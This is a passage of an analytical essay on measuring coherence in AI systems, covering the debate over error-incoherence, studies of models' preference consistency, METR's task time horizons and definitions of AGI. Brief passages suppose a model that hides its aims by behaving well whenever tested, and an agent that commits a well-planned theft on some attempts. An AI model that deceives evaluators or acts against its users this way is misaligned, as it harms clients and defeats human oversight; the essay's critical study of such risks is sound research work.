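RobertM objects that bias in this experiment reflects a lack of ability. The paper introduces bias as the kind of error a model would make if it pursued the wrong outcome, but a model can also be biased because it pursues the right outcome and falls short. A small model's bias therefore doesn't show that it has the wrong aim, and the fall in bias among larger models doesn't show that they have acquired the right one. The researcher who replied found the distinction between ability and propensity unclear and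 did not really answer the objection.

The experiment also measures a slightly different quantity from the others. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so a model starting from the same place would take exactly the same steps. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, whereas for the language models it comes from repeated attempts at one task.

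### Averaging over attempts

Averaging a model's answers can reduce its error-incoherence without changing the model. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance of the averages was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to about 0.23.

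Averaging works only when the model can make several attempts. A person can ask a model the same question ten times, but an agent that has deleted a database cannot go back and average ten decisions. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect variance to build up in long tasks with irreversible actions, unless the agent has some other way to correct its errors. A system that averages a model's answers can also be far more consistent than the model itself, much as the land registry was more consistent than its clerks.

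### The dispute over the word

The paper first called its measure simply "incoherence". RobertM accused it of equivocation because readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it is extremely "incoherent", but it hardly ever makes an error. He asks why this kind of "incoherence" should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. He adds that a broken program like the one that always answers "seven" would be extremely "coherent".

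The researcher who replied agreed about the broken program. RobertM thought the same was true of a rock, but the researcher answered that a rock has no score because there is no task on which to compare its results with the right ones. The researcher thought the imaginary model would be in a much better position than one with consistent errors, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. This is a fair reply about most of the model's errors, but the score is an average over a test, so it barely reflects rare cases. A model could pursue the same bad aim on one task in a million without noticeably changing its error-incoherence.

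The more basic difficulty is that the measure compares separate attempts and does not assess how coherent each one is. Suppose an agent is asked to invest a client's savings. It does so honestly on nine attempts in ten, and on the tenth it carries out an elaborate, well-planned theft. With pass/fail scoring, its error-incoherence is 0.9, although the theft itself is coherent. Another agent books the right hotel and then cancels the booking on every attempt. Its error-incoherence is 0, even though it always undoes its own work.

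The accompanying blog post added to the confusion by illustrating incoherent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. This AI lacks long-task persistence, but it would have high error-incoherence only if it sometimes ran the plant properly. If it got distracted every time, the paper's method would count the meltdown as bias, the kind of error meant to represent consistent pursuit of a wrong outcome.

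A commenter compared the paper with a mistake that the computer scientist Drew McDermott described in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers make this mistake when they give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott argued that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to show, and may mislead other people and, most of all, himself. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the passage by way of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

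McDermott's advice resembles Chalmers's method of barring a disputed word, and it works well here. The main finding becomes "the longer models reason, the higher their G0034". Nobody would conclude from this alone that very capable machines are unlikely to pursue a stable goal. That conclusion requires a further premise about how G0034 relates to pursuing goals, and the name "incoherence" made that premise easy to overlook.

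The comparison is somewhat harsh, though. People do call a witness incoherent for telling a different story each time, although the commenter saw little or no connection between the measure and being an incoherent reasoner. In Carnap's terms, the measure is exact and keeps some similarity to the everyday concept. Another commenter explained how it also relates to goals. A very capable system with a wrong goal would usually achieve that goal, so its failures should be consistent. If a very capable model's failures are mostly inconsistent, that is some evidence that they do not come from a single wrong goal.

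The evidence is weak, partly because a capable system may have good reasons to vary what it does. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, and a novelist who asks a model for ideas does not want the same idea every time. Another commenter raised these cases as an objection to the measure. They don't affect the paper's results, which come from tasks where variation has no such use, but they count against applying the measure to everything an AI might do.

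RobertM's own worry is a model that hides its aims. Such a model might behave well whenever people test it, and the tests would then find neither kind of error. The researcher answered that a deceptive model's failures would show up as bias, because the model consistently brings about a result that people don't want. That is true of the failures people observe, but a model that deceives successfully would avoid failing where people could observe it.

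### The revision

One of the researchers conceded that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. A later reply included an apology for the blog post and described parts of it as sloppy.

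The paper and the blog post now mostly use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The changes to the abstract are small but important. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hägele and colleagues wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised version, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post also describes the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and explains that the framework can't measure hidden or open-ended goals with confidence.

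Changing the name does not change the findings about error. Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, inconsistency shows no single trend as language models get larger, and averaging reduces it. But these findings do not support claims that more capable models are less coherent in another sense, such as having less orderly preferences or undoing more of their own work, because nobody measured those things.

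The revision was incomplete. The abstract still says that in several settings larger models are "more incoherent than smaller models", without specifying that this concerns only their errors. It also still includes the prediction that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A new name alone is not enough to support this forecast about risk.

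The researcher defended such forecasts by arguing that regular relations between model size and error have often held from toy systems to highly capable ones, and that measurements predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. This is reasonable for total error, which has fallen steadily as models have grown. It is less convincing for the share of error that comes from variance, because the paper found that whether this share rises or falls as models grow depends on how hard the questions are, and questions that were hard for the models of 2025 may be easy for later ones.

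### Several kinds of failure behind one number

A forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but argues that the measure lumps three different faults together. In the first, which the post's author often sees when using Claude for programming, a model reads an important instruction but has lost track of it by the time it acts, thousands of words later. In the second, the model misses a danger that it could have discovered by asking one question. In the third, the model has all the relevant information but does the harmful thing anyway because its values are faulty.

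The post proposes a test in which researchers revisit the failures in the paper's data and repeat the important information just before the model makes its decision. Any failure that disappeared would belong to the first kind. Letting the model ask for more information should then remove failures of the second kind, leaving only those caused by faulty values. The author has not run the test but predicts that loss of earlier information explains most of the inconsistency, especially in long tasks.

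The proposal is sensible, but not all of these faults are inconsistencies. A model that never looks for a certain danger will fail the same way each time, and so will one with stable but faulty values. The paper's method would count both as bias. The test would still show something that error-incoherence can't, since two models with the same score might fail for different reasons and need different repairs.

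### Evidence from later studies

No one seems to have directly replicated the paper on newer models, but several studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of it. In the most relevant, *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers usually clustered on a single option, and on many questions all of them were identical. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in those designed for reasoning.

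This does not necessarily contradict the idea that more capable models make less consistent errors, because Shen and Yao left out every question where the most common answer was right. Failures on those questions are the most likely to be lapses. A large model might have many occasional lapses and a few mistakes it repeats every time. The paper's measure would mostly pick up the lapses, while Shen and Yao would see only the repeated mistakes.

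Their study shows a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve. In the earlier example, the model picks the right option on 40 per cent of its attempts. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three other options, each gets 20 per cent, and a vote among enough attempts will almost certainly be right. If all the wrong answers are B, B gets 60 per cent, and more attempts make B more likely to win the vote. Further reasoning doesn't always help either. When Qwen3-8B first gave a wrong answer without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26 per cent of the time on one test of knowledge and 62 per cent of the time on a test that uses stories.

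Two other studies cast some doubt on the importance of length. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) looks for signs of uncertainty within single attempts, across 23 combinations of model and test. In 14 of them, the early part of the reasoning best predicted failure, which suggests that the model had committed to a mistake early on. In the other nine, signs of uncertainty kept accumulating until the end. The length of the reasoning did not differ systematically between the two groups. Since the study doesn't compare repeated attempts, neither pattern corresponds exactly to bias or variance.

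*HyperLogic* (2026) tests seven newer models on logical reasoning in Chinese. On its hardest questions, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. On the easiest questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models wrote more when they were wrong, but on the harder ones they wrote more when they were right. These figures concern accuracy, so they can't show whether newer models' errors have become more or less consistent. They do suggest that long reasoning, which accompanied inconsistent errors in 2025, may now often be a sign that a model is solving a hard problem.

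## Measuring coherence by preferences and by length of task

Error-incoherence depends on how much a model's answers to one question vary. It does not measure whether the model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other, or whether the model can finish a long task. Researchers have measured both, and more capable models generally do better, but the scores also reflect things other than coherence.

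### Choosing between outcomes

In an early study, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues tested whether a GPT model made consistent budget choices, as Choi and colleagues had done with the Dutch panel. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), accept that models can choose rationally in such experiments, but object that a few budget decisions cover too little. They tested the coherence of 23 language models' preferences using a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".

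The researchers showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the options in case the model favoured one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. A program repeatedly picked new ones, giving priority to pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had seldom come up.

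They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility, μₓ, and a variance, σₓ², because the value a model puts on an outcome may differ from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ (phi) is a function based on the bell curve. It turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into about 84 per cent, and large numbers into nearly 100 per cent. For example, if a horse has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84 per cent of the time.

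The researchers measured fit by checking how often the fitted utilities correctly predicted which of two outcomes the model would favour, on pairs left out of the fitting. They measured transitivity by picking sets of three outcomes at random and calculating the probability of a cycle, the pattern that a money pump exploits.

### How the scores changed with capability

Mazeika and colleagues measured general capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Models with higher MMLU scores had fewer cycles, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. For a model choosing at random, the probability would be 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The utility function also fitted steadily better as models grew.

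Part of the fall in cycles may reflect firmer preferences. Suppose two models both rank x above y above z. The first picks x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent of the time, and x over z 95 per cent of the time. If we draw one answer to each question, the chance of a cycle is 5 per cent. The second model's figures are 60, 60 and 70 per cent, and its chance of a cycle is 22 per cent. The second model is closer to indifference, but its ranking is just as consistent. Larger models stated firmer preferences, so the effect of firmness is hard to separate from any gain in consistency.

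The researchers also tested whether models value gambles consistently. Under expected utility theory, a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing should be worth the average of the two outcomes' utilities. The gap between a gamble's expected utility and the utility models assigned to it was smaller in more capable models. When models had to estimate the odds themselves, for instance by judging which Democrat might win the presidency in 2028, the correlation between this gap and MMLU accuracy was −0.68.

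Another test resembles johnswentworth's check on stored values. If working hard brings a 70 per cent chance of promotion and slacking brings a 20 per cent chance, an agent that cares only about promotion should value the two in that proportion. Larger models came closer to this pattern in 20 such scenarios. When the researchers changed the odds so that, for example, hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern largely disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues take this as further evidence that models value some things as means to others. But an agent that accepted the new odds would have adjusted its values to match, so the models may have ignored the stated odds and relied on what usually leads to promotion.

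All of these tests use multiple-choice answers, which may have little to do with what a model does elsewhere. So the researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a small Llama model. This is some evidence that the preferences carry over to open questions, though the models only stated their choices and did not have to act on them.

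One result points the other way. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. As capability rose, the answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides each sum by one plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the larger sum is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because these are worth about $107 and $77. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. The experiment did not test for such reversals, but an agent that kept discounting this way would have inconsistent preferences over time, as Vacillating Vanya does. Mazeika and colleagues instead stress that hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to the distant future.

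### Changes of wording, order and format

If a model's choices changed whenever somebody rephrased the question, we would learn little about the model from its fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions after long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, but the correlation can be high even if many choices between options with similar utilities change.

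The order of the options had a clearer effect. When models had no firm preference, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They therefore average over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference. As evidence, they show that a utility function fits the averaged choices much better.

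That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a slight tendency to choose whichever option is labeled A, unrelated to indifference, would produce the same results. The tendency would decide only close choices, since a strong preference would outweigh it, and averaging over both orders would cancel it and improve the fit. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a model's ranking, but someone who asks the question only once still gets an answer that may depend on the order of the options.

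What models choose can also conflict with what they say about their choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The denial could be insincere, or the model's preferences could depend on the form of the question, and the choices alone don't show which is right.

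*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found a similar problem in six models that were judging flights, apartments and hotels for a person who had described their preferences. The study compared the models' judgements about items with their judgements about offers, which were items with prices attached. The judgements persistently disagreed, particularly between the two types of question. In an invented example, a model might value a direct flight at $100 more than one with a stop, but choose the flight with a stop when it costs only $60 less. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show directly what the models themselves prefer. But an agent that bought flights using such judgements could waste its user's money, much as Grace's Assistant-Bot did.

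The most direct challenge is to the assumption that inconsistencies are only noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses a kayak over a horse 60 per cent of the time and a horse over a parrot 84 per cent of the time, the condition requires it to choose the kayak over the parrot at least 84 per cent of the time, the higher of the two figures. A rate of 69 per cent would violate the condition, although there is no cycle. The study found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, and concluded that no single ranking could explain them if every outcome had the same kind of random noise. Several rankings predict the choices better, as they would for the construction crew, whose builders each ranked the colours differently.

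However, the formula in *Utility Engineering* allows noise to vary between outcomes. If the kayak has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 15.5, and the horse and parrot have the values given earlier, the formula predicts exactly the figures of 60, 84 and 69 per cent. Violations of the condition therefore rule out a single utility function with the same noise for every outcome, but not one whose noise varies. They still show that a low rate of cycles leaves much structure in the choices unexplained.

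The rate of cycles also depends on what a model is comparing. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions, and found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and in more for two newer models, Llama-4 (12.2 per cent) and Gemini-2.5 (15.3 per cent). These rates are far higher than the 1 per cent in *Utility Engineering*, perhaps because answers to the same question are often about equally good. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* ranged from a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and most models would probably rank those two the same way every time.

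Transitivity is only one of the conditions for a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of several others, including a form of continuity. If a model prefers bundle of goods A to bundle B, and B to bundle C, and someone gradually changes C into A, the model should at some point be indifferent between the changing bundle and B. A model with no cycles in its preferences could still fail this test by switching abruptly from preferring B to preferring the changing bundle.

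### METR's time horizon

The other kind of measurement is based on the length of tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

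METR estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average two hours. Where there are no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. A curve is fitted that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

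The curve has this form, where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at about 55 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at about 20 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 1.37. On that curve, the model has a 28 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 110 minutes.

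The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may write in one go a program that a person would build up over an afternoon, so it has fewer steps to keep consistent than the human time suggests.

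Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests had too few long tasks to give a more precise estimate. In January METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of them.

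Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the latest figures from a report in The Information, according to which models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

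The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with less certain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

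### Whether a longer horizon means more coherence

METR chooses tasks whose parts depend on each other. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is repairing a complicated program when each repair reveals a new fault and the programmer has to remember what they have already tried. Finishing such a task takes some persistence, but also knowledge and skill.

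Simple arithmetic shows why the horizon cannot separate these. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, and even odds of completing 69. If the risk per step halves to 0.5 per cent, the agent has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, and even odds of completing 138, so its horizon, counted in steps, doubles.

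The risk could halve for different reasons. The agent might make half as many mistakes, or make as many as before but notice and repair half of them. If half of its failures came from drifting away from the task, it might instead have stopped drifting. All three agents would have the same horizon, but only the last would have steadier aims. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. Most of these are abilities, though an agent that adapts well to its mistakes also coordinates its later actions with its earlier ones.

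*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has something like the half-life of a radioactive atom, as it would if its risk of failure were the same at every step. The 80 per cent horizon would then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 18 minutes, close to the reported 20. But METR's results for individual tasks don't fit this pattern. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only once in 32 times, not two thirds of the time.

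The horizon therefore seems to depend more on which tasks an agent knows how to do than on how often it loses track of its goal by chance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent might lose track of its goal on the same task every time. Differences between fields suggest the same conclusion. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see poorly. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, which probably reflects a lack of skill at the task rather than a failure to keep pursuing the goal.

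Researchers can isolate persistence better by giving a model the knowledge and the plan, so that it only has to carry out the steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes such experiments. In models that did not reason before answering, earlier errors made later errors more likely, so the steps were not independent and long tasks were harder than the simple arithmetic implies. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3's accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. This result is better evidence of greater steadiness than a longer horizon is, because a lack of knowledge could not explain the failures.

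Success on a long task is still informative because it requires persistence, whereas an agent can persist and still fail because it lacks knowledge. The rise in horizons therefore shows that AI agents can now persist much longer than before. As with the land registry, however, that persistence may belong to the whole process and not to the model alone.

The length of task a model can complete may also depend on having a clear target. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An agent repairing software can run the program to check its progress, but an agent doing research has no such check on whether an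 idea is worth pursuing. These results could reflect poor judgement, poor persistence without feedback, or both.

### Comparing the trends

The preference studies compare coherence with a separate test of capability. The time horizon, however, is itself largely a measure of capability, so the claim that horizons rise as models become more capable is close to circular. A better test would take models that do equally well on short tasks and see whether the steadier ones do better on long tasks.

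The trends also cover different periods. *Utility Engineering* tested models available by early 2025, while the latest horizons come from late 2026. The table includes error-incoherence for comparison.

| Measure | Sense of coherence | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in choices between outcomes | Preference coherence | Fewer cycles, partly because preferences are firmer |
| Fit of one utility function | Preference coherence | Better fit |
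| Open answers that match fitted utilities | Preference coherence across types of question | More matches, over 60 per cent in the largest models |
| Choices between money now and later | Preference coherence over time | Closer to hyperbolic discounting, which can cause reversals |
| Cycles in judgements of long answers | Preference coherence | No clear trend among three models |
| Time horizon | Long-task persistence, mixed with capability | Rises quickly, but is itself largely a measure of capability |
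| Error-incoherence | Consistency of errors between attempts | No single trend as models get larger |

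## How the definition of general intelligence decides whether AI has it

An AI model with the same test scores can count as AGI under one definition but not another. A definition of AGI has to specify which abilities count, whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and which people the model must match. One proposed definition also requires a kind of coherence.

### An average over ten domains

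*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten broad domains based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of human test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

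| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
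| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading a message | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, and no one seems to have published one for a current model. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in November. Newer models are much better at some of the tasks. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, while Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85 per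 cent. But GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, so even a perfect reasoning score would have raised its total only to 60.

The list of domains comes from research on people, and abilities that vary together in people may not do so in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that anyone who applies these categories to AI needs separate evidence that they fit. In one case it cites, language models' rankings on human psychological questionnaires failed to predict their rankings on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires did not test ability, so this is only indirect evidence against applying the ten domains to AI.

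### Balance as coherence

An average lets a system offset a complete lack of one ability with strength in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) instead changes the formula, and holds that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", which means being good enough in every essential domain.

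The new formula uses the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is:

Mₚ = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

One raises every score to the power p, averages the results and then reverses the power. The exponent controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

- At p = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean, and a point gained in any domain is worth the same.
- At p = 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place. One multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.
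- At p = −1, this is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down a long way.
- As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

The average speed over stretches of road of equal length is the harmonic mean of the speeds on each stretch. If a driver covers nine such stretches at 90 kilometres an hour and a tenth at 10, the tenth takes as long as the other nine together, so the average speed is only 50 kilometres an hour.

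Suppose an uneven system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, while an even system scores 0.7 in all ten.

| Measure | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fourati's combined score | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The uneven system is ahead on the first two measures and well behind on the third. To avoid relying on one exponent, Fourati plots the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the curve's average height (the area under it divided by its width). The result in this example is a tie, but it depends on the range of exponents chosen. The uneven system would win with 0.78 if the range were 0 to 1, and lose with 0.62 if it were −1 to 0.

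Fourati's combined score is 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. Fourati starts from an average of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' current figure, and most of the drop from 58 to 24 comes from GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero too, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, but a billionth would have given about 8. The combined score depends less on the replacement value, and would be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

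The combined score is very sensitive, however, to whether a system scores zero on any ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 per cent for memory storage instead of zero. Its average would rise by 3 points, but its combined score would more than double, to about 55 per cent.

Fourati argues that 24 per cent is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 existing AI tests, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. None of those tests measures lasting memory, so that score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24 per cent. Fourati accepts that any such score is only as complete as the list of tests.

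GPT-5 is not an AGI under either formula, because both require full marks in every domain for AGI, but the formulas give different measures of how close it is. With a lower pass mark, the choice of formula could also change which systems count as AGI. If AGI required an arithmetic mean of 0.8, only the uneven system would qualify, whereas if it required a harmonic mean of 0.6, only the even one would.

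Balance across the domains is different from coherence in every sense that matters to arguments about an AI's goals. A machine could score 95 per cent in all ten domains and still have conflicting aims. A chess program with one fixed goal would score close to zero in most of them. So even if general intelligence requires balance, it doesn't follow that an AGI would have consistent preferences or a single goal, and arguing that it does would confuse two meanings of "coherence".

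Internal coordination is closest to what Fourati means, because the argument for balance is that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. But separate scores for ten domains are weak evidence of how well a system combines its abilities. A model might recognise speech and pictures perfectly and still fail to work out which person in a film is speaking.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also objects to averages, but focuses on how a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. Suppose two models each pass 50 of 100 tasks. The first passes the 50 easiest, and the second passes a mix of easy and hard ones. Their averages are the same, but the first counts as more general because one can predict where it will fail.

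### Whether a general intelligence can have severe gaps

A severe gap in one ability can make others much less useful. A lawyer who formed no lasting memories would have to relearn every case each morning and would never get better at the job, however well she reasoned. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its overall power. They also warn that developers hide such gaps with workarounds. For example, a developer may make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read each time.

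The best evidence on the other side comes from people with severe gaps in their abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new memories of events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, although he could not manage everyday life without other people's care for the rest of his life. A scholar born deaf would score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean of her scores zero, but nobody would deny that she had general intelligence. Fourati could answer that hearing is not an essential domain, but no formula for combining scores can settle which domains are essential.

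A strict formula also makes the choice of domains matter much more. One version of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities. If they had included smell, a program with no sensor for it would have lost a few points on the average but scored zero on the geometric mean.

Dividing a domain more finely has a similar effect. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing came from full marks for recognising speech and two thirds of the marks for its voice. It scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within the domain, the score fell from 60 per cent to about 1. The same calculation reduced the reasoning score from 70 per cent to 19. Fourati concludes that the original scores are inflated. But many well-educated adults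 can't keep time to music, and almost anyone would score zero on something if the tests divided abilities finely enough.

The right formula also depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needs only one of the ten, the arithmetic mean is the natural measure. If every task needs all ten, and each score is an independent chance that the ability works, the uneven system would still be ahead, completing about 3.9 per cent of tasks compared with about 2.8 per cent for the even system. The even system does better where a weak ability slows everything down, like the slow stretch of road.

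Whether a gap matters in practice is therefore partly a question of fact. If an AI with good notes did a year's work as well as a colleague with a normal memory, its lack of built-in memory would hardly matter to an employer. Hendrycks and colleagues could still say that it lacked an ability general intelligence requires, but that claim would depend on their definition.

### One claim and several definitions

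Other definitions don't start from a profile of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the main definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", for instance, rates systems separately for performance and breadth, on a scale from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. It treats autonomy as a separate question.

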